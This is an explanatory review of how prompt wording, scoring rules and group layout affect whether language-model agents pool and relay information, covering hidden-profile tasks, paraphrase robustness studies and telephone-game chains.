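# Prompt sensitivity as a cause of failed information sharing among language-model agents

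## Agent groups, their prompts and the information they must share

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's behaviour changes when someone alters the wording or layout of its prompt, the text that instructs it. Researchers first studied it in single models, which can answer the same question differently after a trivial edit. Language models now also work in groups, which often divide the information as well as the work. Each member then sees only part of what the task requires, so the members have to tell one another what they know, and they frequently fail to. The cause may be a badly worded prompt, a weak model, a hard task or clumsy rules of communication, and researchers can easily misidentify it if their experiment does not separate these possibilities.

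### Agents and system prompts

An agent is a language model run in a loop, with its own prompt, its own memory and a way to send messages or act. Software gives the model a text, the model writes a reply, and the software carries out any action specified in the reply, such as searching a log or messaging another agent. The software then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement and gives the example of a company where the agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with the agents that open computer accounts and set up pay. Two or more agents form an agent group when they exchange messages on one task or share a store of notes.

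The system prompt is the standing text that gives an agent its role, goal and rules before any message arrives. In experiments it often contains the agent's starting facts too. Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent's only information is the text it receives: the system prompt, incoming messages, and any notes or search results the software supplies. Words such as "know" and "believe" are therefore shorthand for patterns in an agent's output. Reid and colleagues use "plan" with the same reservation, to mean that an agent's output would look like planning if it came from a person.

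The layout of the group determines who reads what. In an open discussion, every message goes into one transcript that all members see. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) formalize this case in *Consilience*. Agent $i$ starts with the task, the list of possible answers, the facts everyone holds, and a private set of facts $I_i$. Anything else it learns must come from the transcript $H_t = (m_1, \ldots, m_t)$, which is empty at the start, so a private fact reaches the group only if its holder posts it. In pairwise talk, two agents exchange messages that the rest never see. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it. In a group with a shared store, such as a common file or database, agents write notes and look them up later, and a fact can go unread.

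### The path of a fact

An invented outage shows what can go wrong. (It is a variation on the case with which Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, open their paper.) At 14:05 the checkout page of an online shop stops working. The cause is one of four things: a faulty software release, a struggling database, a surge of traffic or an expired security certificate. Three agents have to find out which. All of them know that a new release went out at 14:00 and that releases caused the last two outages. Each also reads one log that the others cannot open:

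- The application-log agent sees that servers which never received the release are failing too.
- The database-log agent sees that the database is answering at its normal speed.
- The network-log agent sees that traffic is ordinary for the hour.

Together, the three findings rule out every cause except the certificate. Working alone, the database-log and network-log agents would each blame the release. The application-log agent can rule out the release but cannot choose among the other three causes.

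Now suppose the agents form a chain. The application-log agent writes to the database-log agent, which writes to the network-log agent, which proposes a repair for the group to approve. The finding about the servers could be lost at any of these four steps.

The first is disclosure, which requires the agent that holds the fact to state it. The application-log agent might instead write that its log shows errors from 14:05 onwards, which is true but gives the other agents no new information. An agent can also omit a fact because it wrongly treats it as common knowledge. Reid and colleagues classify this failure as "deficient theory of mind", meaning wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want.

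The next step is relay, in which an agent passes on a fact it received from another agent. The database-log agent could shorten the message to "application errors confirmed on several servers" and leave out the one detail that mattered, that those servers did not have the release. An open discussion has no relay step because every agent reads the original message.

Uptake means that the receiving agent believes the fact and uses it in its own answer or action. The network-log agent may receive the full finding and still propose undoing the release, because two earlier outages suggest doing so.

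Finally, the group has to reach a joint decision. Even three agents that each lean towards the certificate can disagree about who should act, or approve the first repair anyone proposes.

Small losses add up along this path. If a task needs three facts, and disclosure, relay and uptake each have a 90% chance of success for each fact, all three facts arrive with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%, assuming the steps are independent. In practice they probably aren't, because agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses. One misleading phrase in a shared prompt could make every agent fail at the same step.

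### Three ways to edit a prompt

"Varying the prompt" can mean any of three things. The table shows each applied to one sentence from the application-log agent's system prompt.

| Edit | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None (original) | Discuss the outage with the other agents and report any relevant findings from your log. |
| Presentation change | DISCUSS the outage with the other agents, and REPORT any relevant findings from your log. |
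| Paraphrase | Talk the outage over with the other agents and tell them about anything in your log that bears on it. |
| Changed instruction | Discuss the outage with the other agents and report all findings from your log. |

A presentation change alters layout, order, punctuation or formatting without changing the content of the words. Moving the sentence to the end of the prompt would be another example. A paraphrase rewords the instruction and is meant to keep its meaning. A changed instruction tells the agent something new, even if the edit is short. The changed instruction in the table is closer to the original wording than the paraphrase is, but replacing "any relevant findings" with "all findings" means the agent no longer judges what is relevant.

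Only presentation changes and paraphrases test sensitivity to wording in the strict sense. Both leave the agent's task unchanged, so an agent that reliably followed instructions would do the same thing under either version, and any shift in behaviour is due to the wording. Changing "any relevant" to "all" gives the agent a different instruction, so an agent that then discloses more is behaving as it should. That result may be very useful to the system's operator, but it is evidence that the original instruction was poor, and provides little evidence about whether the agent responds inconsistently to equivalent instructions.

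The remedies differ as well. If a changed instruction works better, researchers can adopt it. Different results from equivalent paraphrases are a worse problem, because the score of any single prompt then depends partly on arbitrary wording. Published work does not always distinguish changes in instruction from changes in phrasing. For instance, the "prompting strategies" that Li and colleagues compare range from a more cooperative tone to an explicit order to share everything.

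Language models usually produce their output with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different results on different runs. A difference between two wordings counts as a wording effect only if it is larger than this variation. Paraphrases also never match exactly in meaning; "anything that bears on it" is perhaps slightly broader than "any relevant findings". If one paraphrase changes the outcome, the reason may therefore be that it slightly changed the instruction. That explanation is much less plausible when a dozen paraphrases give widely different results that don't follow their differences in meaning.

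### The hidden profile

The outage is an example of a hidden profile, a group task in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, but pooling the facts that only one member holds reveals the right one. The design comes from social psychology, where Stasser and Titus (1985) illustrate it with an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Seven facts favour option A and four equally convincing facts favour option B, so a fully informed person picks A. The facts are then divided among three people. Each person gets all four facts for B, the same one fact for A, and two of the other six facts for A, which no one else gets. Everyone then has three facts for A and four for B, and so prefers B. If they shared everything they knew, they would again have seven facts for A and four for B.

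In the experiment, students met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight attractive attributes, and his rivals had four each. When every member read the complete profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose him. When the same facts were split among the members, 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion did not help much. In the version where the split facts pushed everyone towards the same rival, 25% of the students preferred the best candidate before the discussion and 20% after it, while support for the rival grew from 61% to 75%. The seven groups that chose the best candidate with split facts all had at least two members who favoured him before the discussion.

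Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is statistical. People mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up if more members hold it. If each member who holds a fact brings it up with probability $p$, a fact that $n$ members hold comes up with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of entering the discussion, and a fact known to one has a 30% chance. The same calculation applies to a group of agents that each report a selection of their facts. The other part of the explanation is advocacy, meaning that people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

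Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found, as Babu and colleagues summarise it, that groups discussed substantially more common information than unique information. Groups facing a hidden profile were also significantly less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. According to the account in Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, decision quality correlated with how much of the unique information was mentioned (0.56) and less strongly with how far the discussion focused on it (0.25).

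Even people can fail to use information after it has been disclosed. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants their own partial facts and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact was shared. Participants kept to their first preference and hardly ever solved the problem, even though they now had all the facts they needed.

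Human groups also respond to instructions. Nicholson and colleagues report an experiment in which groups that had to exchange facts before stating preferences solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, against 7% for groups that stated preferences first. This difference in instructions is equivalent to a change of prompt. Comparisons between people and agents therefore need care, because the instructions in the two literatures differ. Stasser and Titus warned their students that other members might have information they lacked, while Li and colleagues do not tell their agents whether the facts differ between agents. An agent group that does worse than the students did in 1985 may do so because it lacks that warning.

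### Three scores and one question

Experiments with agents usually report three scores. The before-discussion score is the accuracy of the members when each answers from its own facts alone. The after-discussion score is their accuracy after they exchange messages. The full-information score is the accuracy of a single agent that starts with all the facts, which serves as the group's ceiling. A low before-discussion score means that a group cannot succeed by guessing or by following its members' first impressions. A high full-information score means that the model can solve the task, so a low after-discussion score suggests that something went wrong between the agents.

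Li and colleagues also tested people on three of their tasks. The human score was 0.125 before discussion, 0.385 after it, and 0.604 with full information. Discussion therefore closed $(0.385-0.125)/(0.604-0.125)$, or about 54%, of the gap between the pre-discussion and full-information scores. Agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, closed less than a third of their own gap on the same tasks. The full-information score is a conventional ceiling that groups can occasionally beat. Babu and colleagues report that groups under their communication controller sometimes did better than a baseline in which every agent saw all the evidence.

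The gap between the after-discussion score and the full-information score measures how much a group loses, but not where the loss occurs between disclosure and decision, or why. To measure how much of a group's failure to pool its facts comes from the wording of its prompts, an experimenter would hold the model, the task and the layout of the group fixed and change only the wording. Suppose the outage agents have a full-information score of 0.90, and ten faithful paraphrases of their prompts give after-discussion scores between 0.28 and 0.35. Wording would then account for very little of the gap. If the same ten paraphrases gave scores from 0.25 to 0.85, wording would account for most of the gap, and a published score from any one of them would mean little by itself.

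## How much wording affects a single model

A group of agents is affected by the sensitivity to wording of the model it runs on. Early estimates of that sensitivity in models working alone were large. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave open-weight models the same tasks in equivalent formats that differed only in details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. In the worst case, accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two formats.

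That figure is a spread, the best accuracy minus the worst over a set of equivalent prompts. If $A_i$ is the accuracy under prompt $i$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i.$$

Suppose a model scores 0.74, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.41 under four formats. The spread is $0.74 - 0.41 = 0.33$, or 33 points. Without the last format, it would be 6 points. Spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and it never shrinks as researchers try more formats, so the largest reported spread is a poor guide to the effect of a typical edit. The standard deviation, which uses all the scores, is about 0.13 in this example.

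### How a scoring rule can create sensitivity

A model can give the same answer to two versions of a prompt and still receive different marks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arose this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. It varied the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the way the prompt asked for a reply, but left the question unchanged. Four of the models were small open ones, such as Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the newest, GPT-4.1-mini, which dates from April 2025.

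Older multiple-choice evaluations often used log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to each option label as the next piece of text and counts the most probable label as the model's choice, without letting the model write an answer. This works if the template leads the model to begin with a label. Under another template, the model might be about to write "The answer is B", with a probability of 0.97 on "The", 0.012 on "A" and 0.009 on "B". The evaluator would then record A, although the model would have answered B.

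Rigid matching of written answers causes a similar problem. A common scoring rule for open questions takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the response). If the reference answer is "his older brother", that exact response scores 1. The response "It was his older brother" has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.75. A template that encourages full sentences would therefore lower the score without making any answer worse.

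Hua and colleagues replaced these rules with a judge, a second language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the response, then decides whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 0.25. With the judge, the average was 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a slip, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost the same results. So did a careful rule-based scorer on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where software checked whether two expressions were algebraically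 equal. The problem was therefore bad scoring rules, and a judge model is only one way to fix it.

Better scoring did not remove all of the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues measured whether different templates rank the models in the same order, using a correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, better scoring raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Adding the three proprietary models raises the GPQA figure to 0.90, but models are easier to rank when their abilities differ widely.

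Human annotators then marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same verdict for 73% of the questions, and for 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The model always chose its most probable next word in these tests, so random sampling does not explain the differences. Hua and colleagues read the figures as a sign of stability. That reading has some merit, because requiring 12 identical verdicts is strict. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing a verdict, only 73% of questions would get the same verdict under all 12 templates ($0.974^{12} \approx 0.73$).

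Even so, about a quarter of the questions were answered correctly under one template and incorrectly under another. Average accuracy doesn't show this when the gains and losses cancel. If one template gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and another does the reverse, the spread is zero although both answers changed. An agent diagnosing a single outage gets only one prompt and one attempt, so such changes can't cancel out.

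### Paraphrases and presentation changes in multi-step work

The templates of Hua and colleagues mixed new wording with new formatting. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, separated the two, and tested models that reason or act over several steps. They made five variants of each question:

- a paraphrase of the whole question
- a version with two or three common words replaced by synonyms
- a version with sentences or clauses in a different order
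- a version in a new layout, such as bullet points
- a version with an irrelevant sentence added

Zhang and Guo call the first two "meaning-bearing rewrites" because they change the words that carry the content, although the meaning should stay the same. Both are ordinary paraphrases. The other three are presentation changes, though the last fits only loosely because it adds words.

The main study tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. Two contained mathematics problems, and the third contained questions that require facts from several documents. Each model worked in two scaffolds, which are software routines around the model. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the other, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. Zhang and Guo call each combination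 of model, benchmark and scaffold a cell. There were 60 cells, plus eight more for comparing the models that wrote the paraphrases. The cells covered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 variants.

The inconsistency rate is the share of questions on which the agent's answer to the variant differs from its answer to the original, whether or not either is correct. Suppose that, in one cell, paraphrases change 40% of the answers, synonyms 32%, reordering 16%, layout 8% and the added sentence 18%. The first two average 36% and the other three average 14%, so the gap between the two kinds of edit is 22 points.

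The raw comparison could be unfair, because a full paraphrase changes much more of the text than a new layout does. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average edit distance was 0.480 for paraphrases and 0.078 for layout changes. Zhang and Guo therefore matched the edits by severity. Within each cell, they sorted all variants into ten bins by edit distance, took equal numbers of both kinds from each bin, and recalculated the gap. The gap rose from 18.90 points to 19.69 and was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Results were similar with three other measures of severity, including the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings.

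The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Leaving out the Qwen models reduces the average gap to 11.10 points over 48 cells, which implies an average of around 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, but a small 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked that the question was still the same. If the checker let through some paraphrases that altered the problem, an agent would have been right to answer differently, and those cases would inflate the gap.

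Other results in the paper are weaker still. When a second judge from another company re-examined 1,486 decisions, its agreement with the first was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells. Zhang and Guo had also predicted that the gap would appear mainly when a capable model worked on a manageable task. On Qwen2.5-14B, a model they had held back for this test, the gap was 1.08 points in those conditions and 0.38 elsewhere. In the accompanying breakdown of the original models, the gap was positive in 14 of 28 cells. That doesn't fit with 64 out of 68, which allows only four exceptions, unless the two counts were calculated differently.

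The agents' traces, which are step-by-step records of what they wrote and did, suggest how a reworded question leads to a different answer. Zhang and Guo compared 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B. At the first step, paraphrases and presentation changes left the agent about equally close to its original path. From the second step on, its written reasoning drifted further from the original after a paraphrase than after a presentation change, by 5.6 points of similarity at step 2 and 9.3 at step 3. They call this "stealth divergence" because someone who checked only the first action would miss it. Paraphrases also affected slightly more of the later steps, by 0.17 of a step on average. In the main group of models, this last difference appeared clearly only on the easier mathematics problems, so it may not be general.

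### A mathematical account of sensitivity

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) proposes an explanation for why replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's response. The explanation is based on Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a complicated function near a known point.

A language model converts a prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them layer by layer. Take the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer, known as a hidden state, and treat the rest of the model as a function that turns $\mathbf{h}$ into $\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$, the log probability that the next token is $y$. (A token is a word or part of a word, and here $y$ is the correct answer.) Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$, which differ by $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$. If the difference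 is small, the change in the log probability is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi$ records how strongly the output responds to a small movement of the hidden state in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

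$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|.$$

If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. Suppose instead that the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 70 apart. The bound is then 1.4, which allows the probability to change by a factor of up to $e^{1.4}$, or about 4. An answer with a probability of 0.20 under one wording could have a probability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.81 under the other.

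Liu and Chu measured both quantities in models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class instead moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models do not group equivalent prompts internally, so a model that has learned to respond well to one phrasing may not respond well to another. Within each family, models with a higher bound also tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, as one would expect if later layers were acting on that difference.

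The account explains how equivalent prompts can produce different outputs but does not predict when they will, because a high upper bound permits a large change without requiring one. The argument also uses a first-order approximation, which holds when $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is small, to reach a conclusion that depends on $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ being large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Their comparison with the image classifier is loose, because they rescaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from vectors that were not rescaled this way. Besides, hidden states in language models usually get longer with depth.

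Liu and Chu study the probability that the next token is the correct answer, which is close to the quantity that Hua and colleagues found misleading. Liu and Chu report that the template usually explains more of the variation in the model's raw score for that token than the question does. This could be partly because some templates lead the model to begin with an option label and others with an ordinary word, even when the eventual answer is the same.

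Their comparison of edits also appears to contradict Zhang and Guo. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors changed the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. However, these paraphrases replaced only one to three words, and a large change in hidden states need not change the final answer. Typing errors split familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, which disturbs the hidden states even if the model later recovers the meaning.

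### Reworded tasks in recent agents

The best evidence on recent models comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks where the agent has to use tools. From GAIA, whose questions call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, they used the 165 questions of the validation set. τ-bench has the agent act as an airline's customer service representative for a simulated customer, and Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified as free of errors. Their measure of prompt robustness is

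$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy with the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy with paraphrases of them. An agent that falls from 60% to 51% scores 0.85.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The protocol defines four strengths of paraphrase. Mild paraphrases use synonyms, change the formality or switch between active and passive. Medium ones also reorder the information and restructure sentences. Strong ones make the request conversational and may leave some information implicit. "Naturalistic" ones imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes, as in "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The published results use the naturalistic strength unless the paper specifies otherwise, so they reflect changes in presentation,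 and sometimes in meaning, as well as paraphrase. For example, one naturalistic version of the Eiffel Tower question names Paris, which removes a reasoning step for the agent.

Over both benchmarks together, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public table of results, gives prompt-robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87. Individual results show why the ratio needs care:

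- GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has a score of 0.872 at 60.3% accuracy on Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The loss is about 8 points of accuracy, or two of the 26 tasks.
- GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a perfect 1.000 at 79.5% accuracy, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.
- Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, also has 1.000, but at 20.5% accuracy, as Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records.

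A weak agent can look perfectly robust because it has few successes to lose. The ratio also shows no change when paraphrasing improves performance, or when as many tasks switch from failure to success as from success to failure.

Rewording hurts performance more on GAIA. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, the scores run from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. The row whose accuracy matches the 62.8% given for GPT-5.5 on Princeton's *Agent* page has a score of 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters more on GAIA because the agent has more freedom. A slightly different reading of a customer-service request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but on an open-ended question it can start a different web search, and each later step builds on the result.

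The same experiment is consistent with Zhang and Guo's finding about presentation. Rabanser and colleagues also altered the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields and rewriting dates, and on GAIA they changed capitalisation and added filler words to the question. The median score on GAIA was 1.00 after these changes, against 0.82 after rewording. The comparison is rough because the two sets of edits were not matched for severity, but it includes much stronger models than most of those in *AgentDiff*.

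Layout and formatting alone usually have little effect on recent models' performance, provided the scoring is sound. Rewording the task lowers performance more, by an amount that varies a good deal from model to model. Converted into accuracy, the losses of the five most accurate agents on GAIA range from about 3 to 16 points, with GPT-5.5 at roughly 6. These are average losses, so they are not directly comparable to the 76-point spread in the early work, and the worst single paraphrase could lower accuracy by more than the average. Part of each loss may also be ordinary variation between runs. Both agent experiments reworded the task but not the agent's standing system prompt, which usually contains the instructions about what to share when an agent works in a group.

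## Passing a fact from agent to agent

In *Fishing for the answer*, a project from a 2024 hackathon, independent researchers Lutz and Duri (2024) tried to track how one fact spread through a group of GPT-4 agents. They took the idea from research on fish schools, in which biologists trace how a change of behaviour passes from fish to fish. A program gave one randomly chosen agent the correct answer, 42, while every other agent started with a random guess between 1 and 100. In each round, the program sorted the agents into random pairs to compare answers, and each agent could keep its own or switch. An agent that met the informed one was supposed to switch to 42 and tell its later partners that it had private information too.

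Lutz and Duri ran groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents for eight rounds, once at a temperature of 0.2 and once at 1.2. (Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses its words.) Most groups never fully agreed on 42. The fact spread slowly in the larger groups, especially at the higher temperature, and the logs contain a possible reason. Agents with the right answer justified it by saying "I heard from a reliable source that this is the correct answer", but in one conversation two agents said exactly the same about the number 28. Lutz and Duri suspect that the structure of their prompts let the phrase spread from the right answer to wrong ones, which then persisted because the agents stated them so confidently.

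They write that the spread of information is "highly dependent on group size, temperature, and prompt language". However, they plotted only six runs, one for each combination of group size and temperature, and did not compare prompts. Their remark makes an effect of prompt language plausible, but the experiment did not measure one.

### Spreading through pairs

Lutz and Duri compared their groups with the fastest possible spread of a fact. Each informed agent talks to one partner per round, so the number of informed agents can at most double each round. A group of $N$ agents therefore needs at least $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ rounds (the brackets mean "round up"), which is 2 rounds for four agents, 3 for eight and 4 for sixteen.

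Even perfect agents need luck to reach that minimum. In a group of four, two agents know the answer after the first round. There is a one-in-three chance that the program pairs those two with each other in the second round, in which case the other two still don't know the answer.

A fairer yardstick allows for random pairing. Suppose $i$ of the $N$ agents know the fact. Each of them meets one of the other $N-1$ agents, of whom $N-i$ do not know it, so the expected number of pairs with exactly one informed member is $i(N-i)/(N-1)$. If the fact gets across in such a pair with probability $q$, the number of informed agents in the next round is about

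$$i + q\,\frac{i(N-i)}{N-1}.$$

With sixteen agents and $q = 1$, this gives roughly 2, 3.9, 7.0, 11.2, 14.8 and 16.0 informed agents after rounds one to six. Even agents that never failed would usually need about six rounds, so the four-round ideal makes GPT-4 look somewhat worse than it was. Eight rounds would be plenty for such agents, so the groups that had not agreed by then must have lost the fact in conversation.

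The next table shows the same calculation for lower values of $q$.

| Chance $q$ that the fact gets across | After 2 rounds | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because the formula calculates each round from the previous round's average, which ignores runs that start badly. At $q = 0.5$, the first informed agent has a one-in-eight chance of convincing nobody in three rounds. With only one run per setting, Lutz and Duri could not have distinguished such bad luck from an effect of temperature.

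The probability $q$ depends on both agents in a conversation. If the informed agent states the fact 70% of the time, and its partner accepts it 70% of the time, $q$ is 0.49. A prompt can lower either number. If a request to keep messages short reduced $q$ from 0.8 to 0.5, about 8 of the 16 agents would know the fact after six rounds, instead of 14. About half of the conversations that should pass the fact on would still do so, and someone who read a few of them might see nothing wrong. But the fact would spread more slowly, which matters if the group has to act after a fixed number of rounds.

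The formula also assumes that only the truth spreads. This can fail if agents also attach the "reliable source" phrase to their guesses. If every agent used the phrase for its own number, and two agents who disagreed settled on either number with equal probability, nothing would distinguish 42 from the fifteen random guesses. It would then win in about one run in sixteen.

### Losses along a chain

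A fact can reach an agent by many routes in a group that talks in pairs, but by only one in a chain. If each relay keeps a fact with probability $r$, and losses are independent, the fact survives $k$ relays with probability $r^k$. It survives ten relays 82% of the time at $r = 0.98$, but only 60% at $r = 0.95$. A better instruction that raised $r$ from 0.95 to 0.98 would raise the fact's chance of survival by 3 percentage points over one relay and 22 over ten. Most handoffs also contain more than one fact. With twelve facts and $r = 0.98$, all twelve survive ten relays about 9% of the time ($0.98^{120}$).

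The same arithmetic applies to any exchange in which every step has to succeed, and in one such case a researcher has tested the assumption of independence. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had one agent read up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs and work out which of them a second agent was holding. The first agent could ask exactly $\log_2 N$ yes-or-no questions, so a single wrong answer would usually lose the game. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate closely followed $p^k$ with $p = 0.928$ per question, which comes to 47% for ten questions. The failure rate did not change significantly between early and late questions, and one failure did not make another more likely in the next round. (A sixth model, Claude Opus 5, won only 28 of its 68 games, and Potash left it out of the fit.)

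The value of $p$ depends on the prompts as well as the models. In a pilot, Potash told the answering agent to reply "on the basis of the document alone". An agent that followed this instruction had to say no when asked whether a Spanish media group had to do with Europe, because the document did not state that Spain is in Europe. Only 21% of the agent's 24 answers were yes, when about half should have been. The questioning agent, which could not see the document, would have accepted each false "no" and ruled out the right paragraph. Potash treated this as a fault in the prompt and replaced the phrase with permission to use ordinary world knowledge.

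Each question in that game is a new problem, but a relay chain repeatedly processes the same text in the same way, so the assumption of independence is often false for the chain.

One reason is that some facts are easier to lose than others. Suppose that half the facts in a message always survive and the other half survive each relay with probability 0.90. The average survival rate is 0.95 after one relay and 0.67 after ten, higher than the 0.60 expected if every fact survived each relay with probability 0.95 ($0.95^{10}$). The average doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of the more fragile facts are lost after ten relays. In the checkout outage, the time of the first errors would probably survive more summaries than the detail about servers without the new release.

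Another reason is that a text can stop changing after repeated passes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small open models translated English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. A judge model then split each result into single claims and checked them against the original. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 cycles through Thai, it was about a small car that had received compensation after hitting a rock.

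Their most demanding chains sent each document through four languages per cycle, and only 5.4% of the claims were still correct after ten cycles. A constant $r$ of about 0.75 per cycle fits this figure but would leave almost no correct claims after 100 cycles, when the measured value was 4%. Either the surviving claims had become stable, or the judge gave a little credit by chance. Temperature also affects the decline. Near zero, English–French chains lost some accuracy in the first two cycles and then held steady, as one would expect of a model that gives nearly the same output for the same input. Once a cycle returns its text unchanged, the next cycle will too. At a temperature of 1.0, the errors kept accumulating.

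Finally, $r^k$ does not apply if later agents can see the original. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, so a fact that the second agent dropped was still available to the third. Over three agents, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so the later agents removed more of these claims than they added. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Access to the original prevents a steady decay, but a rewrite can still damage a correct answer.

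### Telling agents to be accurate

Several telephone-game experiments have varied what the agents are told to do with a message. An early one came from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed 20 texts through 50-step chains on six models, among them GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Some chains had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, some had to take inspiration from it, and some had to continue it. For each result they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and then fitted a line

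$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}.$$

A slope $s$ near 1 means the texts kept their initial differences, while a slope near 0 means they ended up much alike however they had started. Perez and colleagues use $1-s$ to measure how strongly the texts converged. Convergence was strongest when the agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it.

They also repeated the experiment with different phrasings of the same instructions and saw similar trends, which suggests that the task mattered much more than its wording. However, their four measures describe a text's style rather than its facts, so a handoff could lose a port number while keeping the same tone, difficulty and length.

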